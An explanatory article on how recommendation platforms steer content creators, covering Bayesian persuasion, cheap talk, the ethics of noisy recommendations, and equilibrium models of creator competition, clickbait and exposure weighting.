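# How platforms steer content creators: information, incentives and honesty in recommendation systems

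## How a platform can influence what creators make

A recommendation platform, such as YouTube, TikTok or Spotify, is an online service that chooses which content to show each user. These platforms make little of that content themselves and rely on creators, whom some papers call providers or producers. A creator is anyone who decides what content to produce and gains from being seen, through advertising income, sales, reputation or influence. Platforms therefore have a stake in what creators decide to make, because a ranking algorithm cannot recommend a good plumbing course if nobody films one.

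A platform can steer creators, meaning change what they produce, in three ways. It can give them information about what audiences want, change their exposure (the views or user time it allocates to their content), or pay them. Much of the research is about whether a platform needs to deceive anyone to do these things, and who gains when it does not.

### Who knows what

A platform can influence what creators make because it knows more than they do about what users want. According to *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023), a platform observes its whole user population, and its models estimate how much a given user would like a given item. To the extent that those models generalise, they also cover items that nobody has made yet. A creator interacts with only a small fraction of users. If a creator's new series flops, it may be that nobody wants that kind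 of series, that people want it but find this one badly made, or that a dozen rivals already offer something similar. Each cause calls for a different response, but the creator sees only the low numbers, while the platform has the data to tell the causes apart.

Creators know things a platform doesn't, such as what they are good at, how much time and money a new format would take, and how much risk they can bear. The platform has to estimate these things or ask, and a creator may not answer candidly. Users know their own tastes but rarely state them, so the platform relies on engagement (measured reactions such as clicks, likes and watch time), which may differ from what users value. Boutilier and colleagues note that a service generally can't observe how much a listener truly enjoys a playlist, and that some services have started surveying users to find out. A platform therefore has to estimate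 user welfare, the total value that users get from the content they see. When it tells a creator that demand for something is high, it is usually predicting engagement.

### Information, exposure and payment

A platform can influence what creators make by paying them or by giving them information. A bonus for cookery videos makes those videos more profitable, while a message that many users are looking for them changes only how profitable the creator thinks they are. Dughmi and Xu (2016), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, use this difference to separate mechanism design from persuasion. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for self-interested participants, covers steering people with goods, services or money. Persuasion, as they define it, relies on knowing more than the person being persuaded.

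Exposure, like payment, changes what a creator earns, but the platform provides it by directing its users' attention instead of spending its own money. Boutilier and colleagues give a small example with two creators and eight users. Five users are closer in taste to the first creator and three to the second, and a creator who draws fewer than four users in a period leaves the platform. If the platform gives every user the closest match, the second creator leaves after one period, and three users are left with content that suits them badly. If the platform instead sends the second creator one of the five users, who likes the two creators almost equally, both creators stay. That user gets a slightly worse match, the first creator loses one viewer, and the other three users keep the creator they prefer.

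*Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) models the whole recommendation algorithm as a way to influence creators. Before creators put in any effort, the platform commits to a rule for dividing viewers' attention among categories of content, levels of quality and advertisements. It can then reward content aimed at one group of viewers with attention from another group. The rule must be incentive compatible, meaning that each participant does best by reporting truthfully and acting as the platform intends. Otherwise, the platform would allocate attention based on false reports.

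### Messages, with and without commitment

The theory of the information lever has a sender (here the platform), a receiver (here the creator) and a state, which is a fact that only the sender knows. The sender and receiver start with the same probabilities for the possible states. A signalling scheme is a rule that sets the probability of sending each message in each state. Two extreme examples are always publishing the true figure and never writing to anyone. Other schemes fall between these extremes and reveal only some information about the state.

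Commitment is the sender's ability to fix its signalling scheme in advance and be believed to follow it. *Information Bargaining* (2025) breaks this into three parts: the sender chooses the scheme before it knows the state, tells the receiver honestly what the scheme is, and then draws its messages as the scheme prescribes. In Bayesian persuasion, the sender uses a scheme it has committed to in order to influence a rational receiver. When the receiver hears a message, it updates its starting probabilities by Bayes's rule, using what it knows of the scheme, and does whatever now looks best. Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced the name and the general theory in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011).

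In cheap talk, a message does not itself affect the sender's payoff, and the sender has not committed in advance to when it will send each message. The receiver therefore has to infer what a message means from the sender's motives. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a sender whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's will divide the range of possible facts into intervals and reveal only which interval contains the truth.

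Suppose, for example, that the ideal length of a series is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 episodes. The creator wants to match it, the platform would like 10 episodes more, and each side's loss is the square of its distance from what it wants. If the creator believed exact figures, the platform would add 10 to every one, so exact figures are not credible. The platform can still credibly report "short" for ideal lengths below 30 and "long" for those above it, and the creator responds with 15 or 65 episodes, the middle of each interval. At the boundary of 30, the platform wants 40 episodes, and 15 and 65 are equally far from 40, so it gains nothing by misreporting. With this much conflict, a report with three categories would not be credible.

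Messages can also be public, reaching every creator, or private, reaching one. The difference doesn't matter when there is only one creator, as in the first example below.

### A documentary that the platform always wants

A creator is deciding whether to make a documentary. Demand for it is high with probability 0.3 and low otherwise. Making it brings the creator a gain of 1 if demand is high and a loss of 1 if demand is low, while not making it brings 0. The platform knows whether demand is high or low, but wants the film made either way, perhaps because a fuller catalogue attracts subscribers. Without information from the platform, the creator expects 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 from making the film, and so does not make it.

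Under cheap talk, the creator still never produces. Whatever the demand, the platform sends whichever message makes the creator most likely to produce, so every message it sends must lead to the same chance of production. If that chance were above zero, the creator would have to believe after every such message that the probability of high demand was at least 0.5. But a rational creator's beliefs after the different messages must average out to the starting belief of 0.3, so they can't all be 0.5 or higher.

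Both sides do better under full disclosure. The creator makes the film when demand is high, which happens with probability 0.3, and earns 1 each time, for an expected gain of 0.3. The result is the same if the platform can withhold its figures but cannot forge them. A platform that wants the film made will show good figures whenever it has them, so the creator takes silence as bad news. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes this kind of model, which belongs to the older tradition, from cheap talk.

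Now suppose the platform commits to a noisy rule. When demand is high, it always says "make it". When demand is low, it says "make it" with probability q and "don't make it" otherwise. How large can q be before the creator stops following the advice?

The answer comes from the obedience condition: a receiver who gets a recommendation must do best, given what it implies, by following it. Write λ(θ) for the starting probability of state θ, φ(i | θ) for the probability that the scheme recommends action i in that state, and r(i, θ) for the receiver's payoff from taking action i there. Obedience requires, for every recommended action i and every alternative j,

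Σ λ(θ) · φ(i | θ) · [ r(i, θ) − r(j, θ) ] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all states θ. Dughmi and Xu call this inequality the incentive-compatibility constraint of a signalling scheme, and other papers call a scheme that satisfies it "persuasive". They also show that finding the sender's best scheme is a linear program: maximise the sender's expected payoff over the probabilities φ, subject to these inequalities. Recommendations are all the sender needs, because any scheme with more elaborate messages has an equivalent that only recommends actions.

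For "make it", the inequality is 0.3 × 1 × 1 + 0.7 × q × (−1) ≥ 0, so q can be at most 3/7. At that value, the platform says "make it" in all high-demand cases, which have probability 0.3, and in 3/7 of low-demand cases, which have a combined probability of 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3. A creator who hears "make it" is therefore equally likely to gain 1 or lose 1, and is just willing to make the film. A creator who hears "don't make it" knows that demand is low. The film is made with probability 0.6, twice the probability under full disclosure.

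No other scheme beats 0.6. The creator goes ahead only with a belief of at least 0.5, and since beliefs must average 0.3, this can happen at most 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 of the time. Kamenica and Gentzkow turn this reasoning into a general method. They plot the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief, then draw the lowest concave curve that never falls below the plot. The curve's height at the starting belief is the highest expected payoff a committed sender can get. In the documentary case, the payoff jumps from 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5, so the curve rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the belief goes from 0 to 0.5. At 0.3 its height is 0.6. If the starting belief had been 0.5 or more, the creator would have made the film anyway, and the platform could not have improved on giving no information.

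Their example of a prosecutor and a judge uses the same numbers. The defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and the prosecutor designs an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60 percent of the time, even though the judge knows that 70 percent of defendants are innocent. If the investigation incriminated everyone, the judge would learn nothing from it and acquit. Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020) make the same point about online shops in *Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication*. If a shop always recommends the product it prefers to sell, and that product is bad for the customer, the customer does better by picking one of the others at random.

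The platform gets its extra production only by making the creator worse off. Under the best committed scheme, the creator gains 1 with probability 0.3 and loses 1 with probability 0.3, so the expected gain falls from 0.3 under full disclosure to 0, the same as if the creator ignored the platform. For any smaller q, the creator's expected gain is 0.3 − 0.7q. A platform that settled for q = 0.4 would get the film made with probability 0.58 instead of 0.6, and the creator would strictly prefer to follow its recommendation because the expected gain would be 0.02.

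A noisy scheme doesn't have to harm the receiver's interests this much, at least when those interests go beyond the immediate payoff. Dughmi and Xu describe an investor who picks one of two stocks and considers only short-term returns, and an adviser who wants good long-term returns. Each stock is equally likely to be poor, solid or overheated. Overheated stocks have the best short-term return, but only solid ones do well in the long run. With either full information or none, the investor's expected long-term return is 1/3. The adviser can raise it to 5/9 by recommending the solid stock when exactly one is solid and recommending at random otherwise. The investor still prefers to follow this advice, even judging only by short-term returns.

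In the documentary example, any result above 0.3 depends on the platform's commitment to its rule. When demand is low, the rule requires the platform to say "don't make it" four times in seven, and each time the platform would gain by breaking the rule. *Ex-post Individually Rational Bayesian Persuasion* (2023) proposes, as a safeguard, using only schemes that never require a message worse for the sender than saying nothing. The documentary scheme passes this test, because silence would also leave the film unmade, but the platform still has a reason to break its rule. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) identifies settings in which a sender with less than full commitment gets the same result as one with full commitment, because the receiver allows for strategic disclosure. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to laws, contracts, reputation and publicly registered tests as sources of commitment,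 and they prove that no other form of communication can give the sender a higher payoff than commitment does. Whether creators have grounds to believe a real platform depends on how platforms have behaved in the past.

### Two creators and a niche

When a platform has several creators, it has to consider what each of them expects the others to do. Suppose two creators each choose between a mainstream audience of 200 and a niche audience of either 80 or 140. The two niche sizes are equally likely, and only the platform knows the actual size. Creators who choose the same audience split it equally, so if both serve the mainstream, each gets 100 views and the niche gets nothing.

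A creator who knew that the other would stay in the mainstream would move to the niche, since it is worth 110 on average. But each would much rather the other moved, leaving her the mainstream's 200 to herself. Suppose that neither can see the other's choice and that both follow the same strategy. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing only her own choice, each creator picks the niche about 6 percent of the time, so it stays empty about seven times in eight. There are also equilibria in which one creator moves and the other stays, but the two have no way to agree on who moves.

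If the platform publicly announces the niche's true size, nobody moves when it is 80, because 80 is less than 100. When it is 140, one creator should move, but the creators still have to work out which one. If they manage that, the niche has a creator half the time.

A private suggestion solves both problems. The platform picks one creator and suggests the niche, whatever its size, without revealing that size. Because the platform would make the same suggestion either way, the creator learns nothing about the size from it and expects 110 views from moving to the niche, compared with 100 from staying in the mainstream. The other creator gets no suggestion and, knowing the rule, stays and keeps the whole mainstream audience. Each creator does best by following the plan if the other does, so the niche always has a creator.

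The platform has to make the suggestion privately, or at least name one creator. If it sent the suggestion to both creators and both followed it, each would average 55 views. Boutilier and colleagues warn that a suggestion made to a second creator can shrink the audience suggested to the first, and they conclude that a platform must plan its suggestions jointly. They also consider public notices about under-served audiences, open to any creator who wants to fill the gap. With notices, the platform doesn't have to estimate each creator's skills and costs, but in this example neither creator would know which of them should move. However, a creator may refuse a private suggestion in the hope that the platform will turn to a rival.

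If the platform withholds the niche's size and it turns out to be 80, the creator who moves gets 20 fewer views than under disclosure. The platform could avoid this by publishing the size and subsidizing the move with more than 20 extra views, which it can provide by showing the niche creator's work to some mainstream users. A Google proposal goes further and backs suggestions with a promised audience. The platform would give up the least by claiming that the niche is 140 when it is 80, if creators believe it.

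The table gives the average views under each approach, with a subsidy of 21 views taken from the mainstream creator.

| Approach | Niche served when it is 80? | Creator who moves | Creator who stays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the size | No | 120 | 150 | 270 |
| Private suggestion, size withheld | Yes | 110 | 200 | 310 |
| Publish the size and subsidise | Yes | 120.5 | 189.5 | 310 |
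| Claim 140 every time, and be believed | Yes | 110 | 200 | 310 |

The second and fourth rows are identical, so an honest suggestion and a false claim can't be distinguished by views alone. They differ in what they lead the creator to believe. After the suggestion, a creator who understands the rule expects 110 views on average and knows that 80 is possible. After the false claim, the creator expects 140, and a result of 80 contradicts it. A creator who had learned that the platform always claims 140 would ignore the number, expect the average of 110 and still move. In this example, then, the platform gains no more from lying than from making the honest suggestion.

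Lying becomes useful to the platform if one number changes, so that the niche is either 80 or 110, with an average of 95. Suggesting the niche regardless of its size now fails obedience, since 95 is less than 100. The platform can instead use a noisy rule, as with the documentary, and suggest the niche always when it is 110 and half the time when it is 80. A creator who follows the suggestion either gains 10 or loses 20, but the loss is half as likely, so the creator is just willing to follow. This rule fills the niche three quarters of the time, while a false claim of 110 would fill it every time, for as long as creators believed the figure.

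These cases distinguish four methods that people tend to group together as manipulation. Withholding leaves out a fact, and it does not change the creator's beliefs if the creator knows that the platform would have stayed silent whatever the fact was. A noisy recommendation under an announced rule changes those beliefs by an amount the creator can calculate. A subsidy changes the creator's payoff and works even on someone who knows everything. Misreporting means giving creators a false figure, promise or reason. It raises production beyond what the other methods can achieve only when creators believe something that the platform's conduct does not support.

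Withholding information can mislead a creator who does not know the platform's rule for recommending niches. A creator who assumes that the platform recommends a niche only when it is large would take the suggestion alone as a sign of 140 views. The creator would then hold the same mistaken belief that the lie produces, even though the platform said nothing false.

### Is an announced rule honest?

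In the documentary example, the platform's rule sometimes produces "make it" when demand is low. The platform then knows that the creator will lose 1. But it has published the rule and followed it exactly, and a creator who hears "make it" is correct to believe that demand is equally likely to be high or low. Economists disagree about whether the platform has deceived the creator.

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) distinguishes lying from deception, and by its definitions the platform has deceived the creator. A lie is a message whose accepted meaning is false. If creators take "make it" to mean "demand is high", then saying it when demand is low is a lie, even if the platform has published its rule. If "make it" is an instruction with no accepted meaning about demand, it is neither true nor a lie. A message is deceptive if it leaves the receiver's beliefs further from the truth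 than some other message would have. "Don't make it" would have left the creator correctly certain that demand was low, whereas "make it" leaves them believing that high demand has a probability of 0.5. One of Sobel's examples has the same structure: the sender always uses one message in one state and randomizes between two in the other. He counts this as deceptive even though the receiver is fully rational. The platform's message is also "damaging" in his terms, because another message would have led the creator to a better decision.

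The economists Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, whose view Sobel contrasts with his own, define deception as inducing false beliefs and exploiting them. They count beliefs as false when they conflict with the starting probabilities and the sender's actual strategy. A creator who knows the platform's rule and updates correctly holds no false beliefs in this sense, so an announced scheme does not deceive them. By this standard, the platform's duty is to describe its rule truthfully and follow it.

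The disagreement is about whether to judge each message or the rule that generated it. The platform knowingly encourages a loss in some messages, but the rule offers the creator a bet with known odds, and obedience guarantees that taking the bet is no worse on average than ignoring the platform. A lie offers no comparable protection. However, this protection is weakest under the scheme the platform prefers. With q = 3/7, the creator's expected benefit from listening is exactly zero, so it is hard to argue that the creator accepts some bad advice in exchange for useful information. That argument is stronger when the platform uses a smaller q and leaves the creator a share of the gain.

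A drawback of Sobel's definition is its breadth. It counts partial disclosure as deceptive whenever full disclosure was possible, so the private suggestion about the niche would count if the platform could have stated the size and been believed. A different benchmark would count a message as deceptive if it left the creator worse informed than before. The suggestion is not deceptive by that benchmark, because the creator's belief about the size does not change. "Make it" on a low-demand day is deceptive, because it raises the creator's belief in high demand from 0.3 to 0.5 when demand is actually low. Sobel reports that the US Federal Trade Commission accepts that leaving information out can be deceptive, but asks how a reasonable consumer would be affected and whether the effect is material.

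Philosophy offers some support for treating the announcement as important. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) defines a kind of manipulation in which one person deliberately leaves out true evidence to bring another round to a conclusion. An omission fits the definition only if the other person has no compelling reason to expect it, and a published rule provides such a reason. The definition fits the low-demand day imperfectly, because it assumes that the persuader believes the conclusion, and this platform knows that the film will lose money.

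This assumes that the creator has read the rule and can work out what it implies. A creator who takes every "make it" at face value makes the same films as the careful creator and earns the same average of zero, but expects to earn 1 each time. That belief is false even by the standard of Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani. A platform that knows how few people read its rules cannot rely on having published them.

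## What creators make when the platform only ranks by engagement

The base case for judging any message or subsidy is a platform that ranks content by predicted engagement and gives creators no advice, demand figures or bonuses. Creators find out what works from the views they get. Most research on this case takes the ranking rule as fixed and looks for the equilibria of the game that creators then play. These models usually assume that creators know much more than they could learn from view counts, often including every user's tastes and the algorithm itself. The equilibria therefore describe where well-informed creators could settle, and real creators may never get there.

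### Niches or sameness

Hron, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, study what they call an exposure game. Each creator makes one item, which the recommender represents as a vector, a list of numbers that one can think of as amounts of comedy, cookery and so on. Each user has a vector too. The relevance score ⟨c, s⟩ of item s for user c is the inner product of the two: multiply the matching entries and add up the results. The chance that the user sees creator i's item instead of a rival's is a softmax of the scores,

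p(i | c) = exp(⟨c, sᵢ⟩/τ) / Σₖ exp(⟨c, sₖ⟩/τ),

where the sum runs over all creators k. The temperature τ sets how strongly the ranking favours the top item. If a user's scores for two items are 0.9 and 0.6, the better match gets 95 percent of that user's attention at τ = 0.1 and 57 percent at τ = 1. A platform raises τ when it explores, meaning that it shows some lower-ranked items to learn how users react. A creator's payoff is her share of attention, averaged over all users. Every item's vector has length one, so creators choose what kind of content to make but not how good it is.

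Hron and colleagues find that exploration works against niche creators, even though it exposes more people to their work. When exploration (τ) is high, a creator's share of a user's attention is approximately 1/n + (her score − the average score)/(nτ), where n is the number of creators. Her average share across users then depends on how well her item suits the average user, so every creator aims for that user. If half the users want cookery and half want gardening, every creator makes a mix of both. One who switched to pure cookery would raise her score by 0.29 with the cooks and lower it by 0.71 with the gardeners. When τ is low, a small lead in score wins almost all of a user's attention. Creators then look for a group they can win outright, and adjust their content slightly towards the users they are most likely to lose to a rival.

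The same pattern appeared when Hron and colleagues simulated creators competing for users whose tastes were estimated from MovieLens film ratings and LastFM listening data. At τ = 1, creators gathered around the average user in both datasets, whether there were 10 creators or 100. The researchers suggest that platforms run such simulations before changing a ranking algorithm. Ordinary A/B tests work poorly for creators, who take time to adapt and can't be split into separate groups without hiding their work from some users. The simulations assume that creators are rational, know everything about the game and fully control how the recommender represents their content. Hron and colleagues call the last assumption perhaps the least realistic.

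Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, trace specialisation to production costs instead. In their model, a creator chooses the length of an item's vector, which represents quality, as well as its direction, which represents genre. An item p costs ‖p‖^β to make, with β at least 1. The platform shows each user the item with the highest score, and a creator earns the number of users she wins minus her production cost. Creators can't each settle on a single item, because a rival could always match one at slightly higher quality and take its users. They therefore randomise, either over quality alone or over genre as well.

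Take two equally large groups who want entirely different things, and let ‖p‖ be ordinary length. An item worth 1 to one group costs 1. An item worth 1 to both has length √2 and costs 2^(β/2), which is more than two separate items cost once β exceeds 2. This is also the exact threshold that Jagadeesan and colleagues derive. If the two groups' tastes are at an angle θ, the threshold becomes

β* = 2/(1 − cos θ),

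which is 4 at 60 degrees and grows without limit as the groups' tastes converge. Up to the threshold, there is an equilibrium in which everyone makes the same genre. Above it, every symmetric equilibrium has several genres, however many creators there are. Specialisation can also make creators better off. With one genre, competition drives their profits to zero, while with several, they can earn a profit.

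These creators also know the users' tastes. A creator who saw only her own view counts would not know θ, or whether anyone wanted a genre she had never tried.

### How much users lose

Unlike the previous two papers, *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) quantifies how much competition between creators harms users. In its model, the platform shows each user the K most relevant items. The user picks the one with the highest relevance plus a random term, which covers whatever the platform could not predict, such as mood. A creator's reward is the total utility of the users who pick her item. The platform therefore rewards engagement, which in this model is the same as user value.

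Yao and colleagues divide the highest possible user welfare by welfare in the worst equilibrium. The ratio is always below 2, so users never lose more than half. When K and the size ν of the random term are large, the upper limit on the ratio is approximately

1 + 1/((1 + ν) log K),

so the loss is at most of order 1/log K. This shrinks slowly: going from 10 recommendations to 100 only halves it. In small simulated markets with five creators and five recommendations, the worst of ten cases had a ratio of 1.42 with little randomness (ν = 0.1) and 1.02 with more (ν = 0.5). The theoretical limits there are 1.84 and 1.52.

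The loss is limited because a creator who earns by engagement receives at least as much as she adds to users' welfare. If she switched to her part of the best possible plan for who makes what, she would earn at least the welfare that this part would add to the existing content. In equilibrium no creator wants to switch, so creators' current earnings must together be at least as large as everything the plan would add. Those earnings sum to current user welfare, so the plan can at most double it. A longer list of recommendations tightens this limit. Creators then earn more than they add, because some of their users would have been nearly as happy with another item on the list.

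Yao and colleagues also come closest to the base case, because their result still holds, with an extra term that fades over time, if creators see only the results of what they have posted. The creators must learn by a no-regret rule, a demanding condition under which their long-run average results are as good as those of the best single choice in hindsight. In simulations with MovieLens data and five creators, the ratio was 1.10 when creators tried something at random 10 percent of the time, but 1.51 when they did so only 0.3 percent of the time. The creators also made more drama, the most popular genre, than was best for users. *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems* (2023) proposes reducing the total reward for serving a group once competition over that group starts to harm welfare.

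The guarantee fails when creators are paid for exposure, meaning by the view. Suppose 100 casual users get 0.01 each from any general-interest video, while 10 enthusiasts get 1 each from a specialist video that only one creator can make. A second creator already serves the casual users. If the specialist switches to general videos, she gets half the casual users, or 50 views, compared with 10 from the enthusiasts, so she switches. Total welfare is then 1 instead of a possible 11, and the ratio between the two grows without limit as the casual users' enjoyment shrinks. If she were paid by engagement, she would get 0.5 from general videos and 10 from specialist ones, so she would serve the enthusiasts. Yao and colleagues use a similar example to prove that welfare under exposure rewards can be arbitrarily bad. They report that platforms use both measures, with engagement more common for established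 creators and exposure for new ones. They leave open what happens when rewards and user value are only partly aligned.

They also assume that the platform knows exactly how relevant each item is to each user. In Wang, Xu and Li (2025), *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare*, the platform instead estimates users' tastes from noisy ratings, using regularisation, which makes the estimates more stable but can blur individual tastes. The estimates decide the ranking and creators adapt to them, so errors affect what creators make as well as what users see. In experiments with MovieLens and Amazon data, the best amount of regularisation was lower when creators adapted than when content was fixed. The theory covers a single user who prefers either popular or niche content, and it shows this difference clearly only for a user who prefers popular content. The equilibrium again assumes that creators know how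 the estimates will reward them.

### Effort when the platform has to learn

Competition also affects how much effort creators put in. *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2026) models identical creators who each choose a quality, and a platform that allocates exposure by rank. Always showing the top-ranked item maximises the quality that users see. But if each improvement takes more effort than the last, the average quality of everything posted is highest when all creators except the last-ranked get equal exposure. A platform that wants both good recommendations now and a strong catalogue later therefore has to compromise.

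Adding competitors can lower the average quality of content. If n identical creators share a fixed reward of 1, each expects 1/n and would lose by spending more than that on average. *Entry Barriers in Content Markets* (Zhu, Xie and Cheung, 2025) uses this argument to show that average quality would fall towards zero if creators kept arriving. It also shows that, under common rank-based rules, established creators compete so hard that a newcomer with the same costs can't enter at a profit. This protects average quality by keeping out equally able creators. In both models, creators know the reward rule and one another's costs, and the platform ranks by true quality.

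*Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, 2026) considers a platform that has to learn about quality from experience. In each period a user arrives, and the platform picks a creator before seeing that period's content. It uses versions of two standard online learning algorithms, Hedge and EXP3, which favour creators with high past scores. A learning rate η determines how much the scores count. Designers usually shrink η in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of periods so far. This ensures that the algorithm does almost as well as the best fixed rule would have done on the same content.

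Creators change their content in response to the algorithm, however. With a small η, one good video barely changes later recommendations. The creator puts in the effort now for a slightly better chance of views later, which she values less than present ones, so she cuts back. Suppose winning a user is worth 1, quality q costs q², and creators value the next period's views at 90 percent of this period's. Hu and colleagues' upper limit on effort under Hedge is then at most 9η. If η = 1/√t, this is about 0.09 after 10,000 periods and 0.009 after a million. The upper limit for EXP3 also falls to zero.

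The proposed remedy is to permanently stop recommending any creator whose content ever falls below a set quality. With ten identical creators, each expects a tenth of the next period's views, which is worth 0.09 to her today. She is therefore willing to put in up to 0.09 worth of effort to keep being recommended, which is enough to produce a quality of 0.3. If the platform sets the threshold just below 0.3, every creator meets it in every period but the last, when she has no future views to lose. If the threshold is too high, creators prefer to make little effort and accept removal.

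Effort under this rule still falls as the number of creators grows. A refined version avoids this problem by giving each creator her own standard and her own share of the audience. Both versions assume the platform sees the quality of all content, including content it did not recommend. They also assume that creators know the algorithm and choose all their content at the start. The threat involves no false statement, but it works only on creators who know about it and believe it.

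*Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025) examines a new creator who decides how much to invest in quality before the platform knows anything about her work. The platform might show new items in a test period and then promote or shelve them, or it might favour whatever already looks best. This choice determines how much more exposure she can expect from better work, and so how much she invests.

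### Quality and clickbait

Ranking by engagement can also reward things that users dislike. In *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024), each creator chooses an amount of quality, q, and an amount of gaming tricks, g, such as misleading headlines or provocation. In the simplest example, engagement is q + g and the production cost is q + γg, with γ below 1, so tricks cost less than quality. A user's utility is q − g/t + α, where t is her tolerance for tricks and α is her utility from an item with neither quality nor tricks. She rejects items with negative utility, and the platform shows her the most engaging of the rest. Being shown is worth 1 to the creator. Creators know the utility function and the mix of tolerance levels among users, but not which user will arrive.

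Let all users have t = 1 and α = 1. A creator can then use one unit of tricks with no quality. Each further unit of tricks needs a unit of quality to stop users from refusing the item. The items with the most clickbait therefore also have the most quality.

Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users who had rated tweets from their own feeds. They used the author's apparent anger as a measure of tricks and the number of favourites as a measure of quality. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Favourites are a poor measure of quality here because they are themselves a form of engagement. The same correlation would appear if angry tweets attracted more favourites regardless of quality.

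Making tricks harder can lower the quality that users consume. In the example, no creator puts in more effort than being shown is worth, which is 1. If tricks take no effort, she can put it all into quality, reaching q = 1 with g = 2. If γ rises to 0.5, tricks take up some of that effort, and the most she can manage is q = 1/3 with g = 4/3. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that publishing the ranking formula might improve quality, because creators would waste less effort working out how to game it. This depends on users being alike. When users differ widely in their tolerance of tricks, quality can be low even if tricks take no effort.

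Users can be worse off under engagement ranking than if the platform recommended acceptable items at random. With random recommendations, creators in the example have no reason to put effort into quality or tricks, and users get α = 1. With engagement ranking and tricks that take no effort, creators produce more quality but add enough tricks to cancel out the benefit, so users get nothing. Immorlica and colleagues prove that random recommendation is better for users whenever users are alike and α is positive. If α is zero or negative, users get nothing under either rule. With two types of user, they construct some cases where engagement ranking is better for users and others where it is worse.

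Even a platform that cares only about engagement may get more of it by ranking on quality. When users have many widely separated levels of tolerance for tricks, each creator targets one small group and has little reason to invest. Total engagement can then be lower than if the platform ranked by quality and ignored tricks, although this does not happen when all users are alike. To rank by quality, a platform would have to estimate it, for instance from user surveys.

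### What engagement reveals about readers

In *The distorting effects of producer strategies*, Stewart, Arechar and colleagues (2024) examined whether higher engagement with false stories means that readers prefer them. They collected Facebook engagement figures and 20,000 accuracy ratings from members of the public for 1,000 headlines from 40 news outlets, half of them mainstream and half known for misinformation. On mainstream sites, stories that seemed more accurate got more engagement, with an average correlation of 0.13. On misinformation sites, stories that seemed more accurate got less engagement, with a correlation of −0.11.

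The researchers then surveyed 511 members of the general public and 119 Twitter users who had shared links to misinformation sites. Both groups were more willing to click on and share headlines they considered accurate. People may not act in a feed as they say they would in a survey, but these answers are inconsistent with a simple preference for falsehood.

Stewart and colleagues explain the discrepancy with a repeated game between an outlet and its readers. The outlet sees how much engagement its last story got before deciding whether the next will be true or false. Readers prefer true stories but are not fully attentive. An outlet that wants to spread misinformation publishes true stories when engagement is low, to win readers back, and false ones when it is high. Suppose readers engage with 60 percent of stories in good weeks and 20 percent in bad weeks, whether or not the stories are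 true. If the outlet publishes false stories in good weeks and true ones in bad weeks, the false stories will appear three times as popular. The headline data fit this account but do not show that outlets follow such a strategy, and Stewart and colleagues accept that the novelty of false stories may also contribute.

This can happen even when an outlet has no agenda. In the model, an outlet that wants only engagement but assumes that readers like false stories responds to good engagement figures by publishing more false stories. Its false stories then coincide with high engagement, which seems to confirm the assumption. If a platform reported those figures to the outlet as evidence of demand, it would reinforce the outlet's mistake, even though the figures were accurate.

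## A three-week test on a short-video platform, and other field experiments

A creator who knows nothing about a platform's algorithm still sees her view counts, and she is likely to treat them as evidence of what people want. A platform can therefore influence her beliefs about demand without messaging her, by changing who sees her work. Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024) propose doing this deliberately in *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators*. They argue that creators crowd into popular topics largely because they can't see the whole audience. They suggest giving badly served users more weight in what creators earn, or letting more creators reach those users. The researchers, several of whom work at Meta, tried a version of this on Instagram Reels, the company's short-video service.

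### Five users and a crowded centre

Their starting example has five creators and five users. The users' tastes are like points on a map, with one user at the centre and the others one unit away to the north, south, east and west. An item's value to a user is 2 minus the distance between them, or zero if they are more than 2 apart. Creators earn the value their items give the users who see them. Users do best when each creator serves a different user, and this arrangement is also an equilibrium.

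But the creators don't know where the users are, so each one tries a small change in a random direction and keeps it only if her earnings rise. This requires much less of creators than the no-regret learning assumed in *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?*, but it can leave them stuck. In the simulation, one creator settles on the eastern user and another on the northern one. Two stay at the centre, and the fifth hovers between the western and southern users, so neither gets a close match.

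Some simplified arithmetic shows why. Suppose that each user sees only the closest item and that the fifth creator is halfway between her two users. Total welfare is then about 8.6 out of a possible 10. The two central creators share one user and earn 1 each. Either could earn 2 by moving all the way to the western user. But if she took only a small step west, she would lose the central user without gaining another, because the fifth creator would still be closer to the western user, so a creator who tests only small changes never discovers the better position.

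Yao and colleagues then halve what creators earn from the central user. Three creators still gather at the centre at first, but two soon leave, one for the west and one for the south. In the simulation, a user may see any of the three closest items, so a creator who moves slightly away from the centre loses only part of the central user's attention and gains part of someone else's. Halving the central user's weight halves the loss and leaves the gain unchanged, which can make the small move worthwhile.

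### Turning satisfaction into weights

On a real platform, nobody knows in advance which users are drawing too many creators. Yao and colleagues therefore set the weights by how satisfied users are. Every user starts with a weight w of 1, and after each period the platform applies the update

w ← w · exp(−α · ū),

where ū is the user's average utility over the period and α is a positive number that sets the speed of adjustment. The platform then rescales the weights to average 1 and keeps them within fixed limits. In practice, it would give one weight to a whole group of similar users.

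If two groups have average utilities of 0.8 and 0.4 and α is 0.5, one update changes their weights from 1 each to 0.90 and 1.10. If creators don't react and the gap persists, ten updates change the weights to 0.24 and 1.76. In simulations, user welfare levelled off early, then rose again once the weights had grown large enough to make creators change their content.

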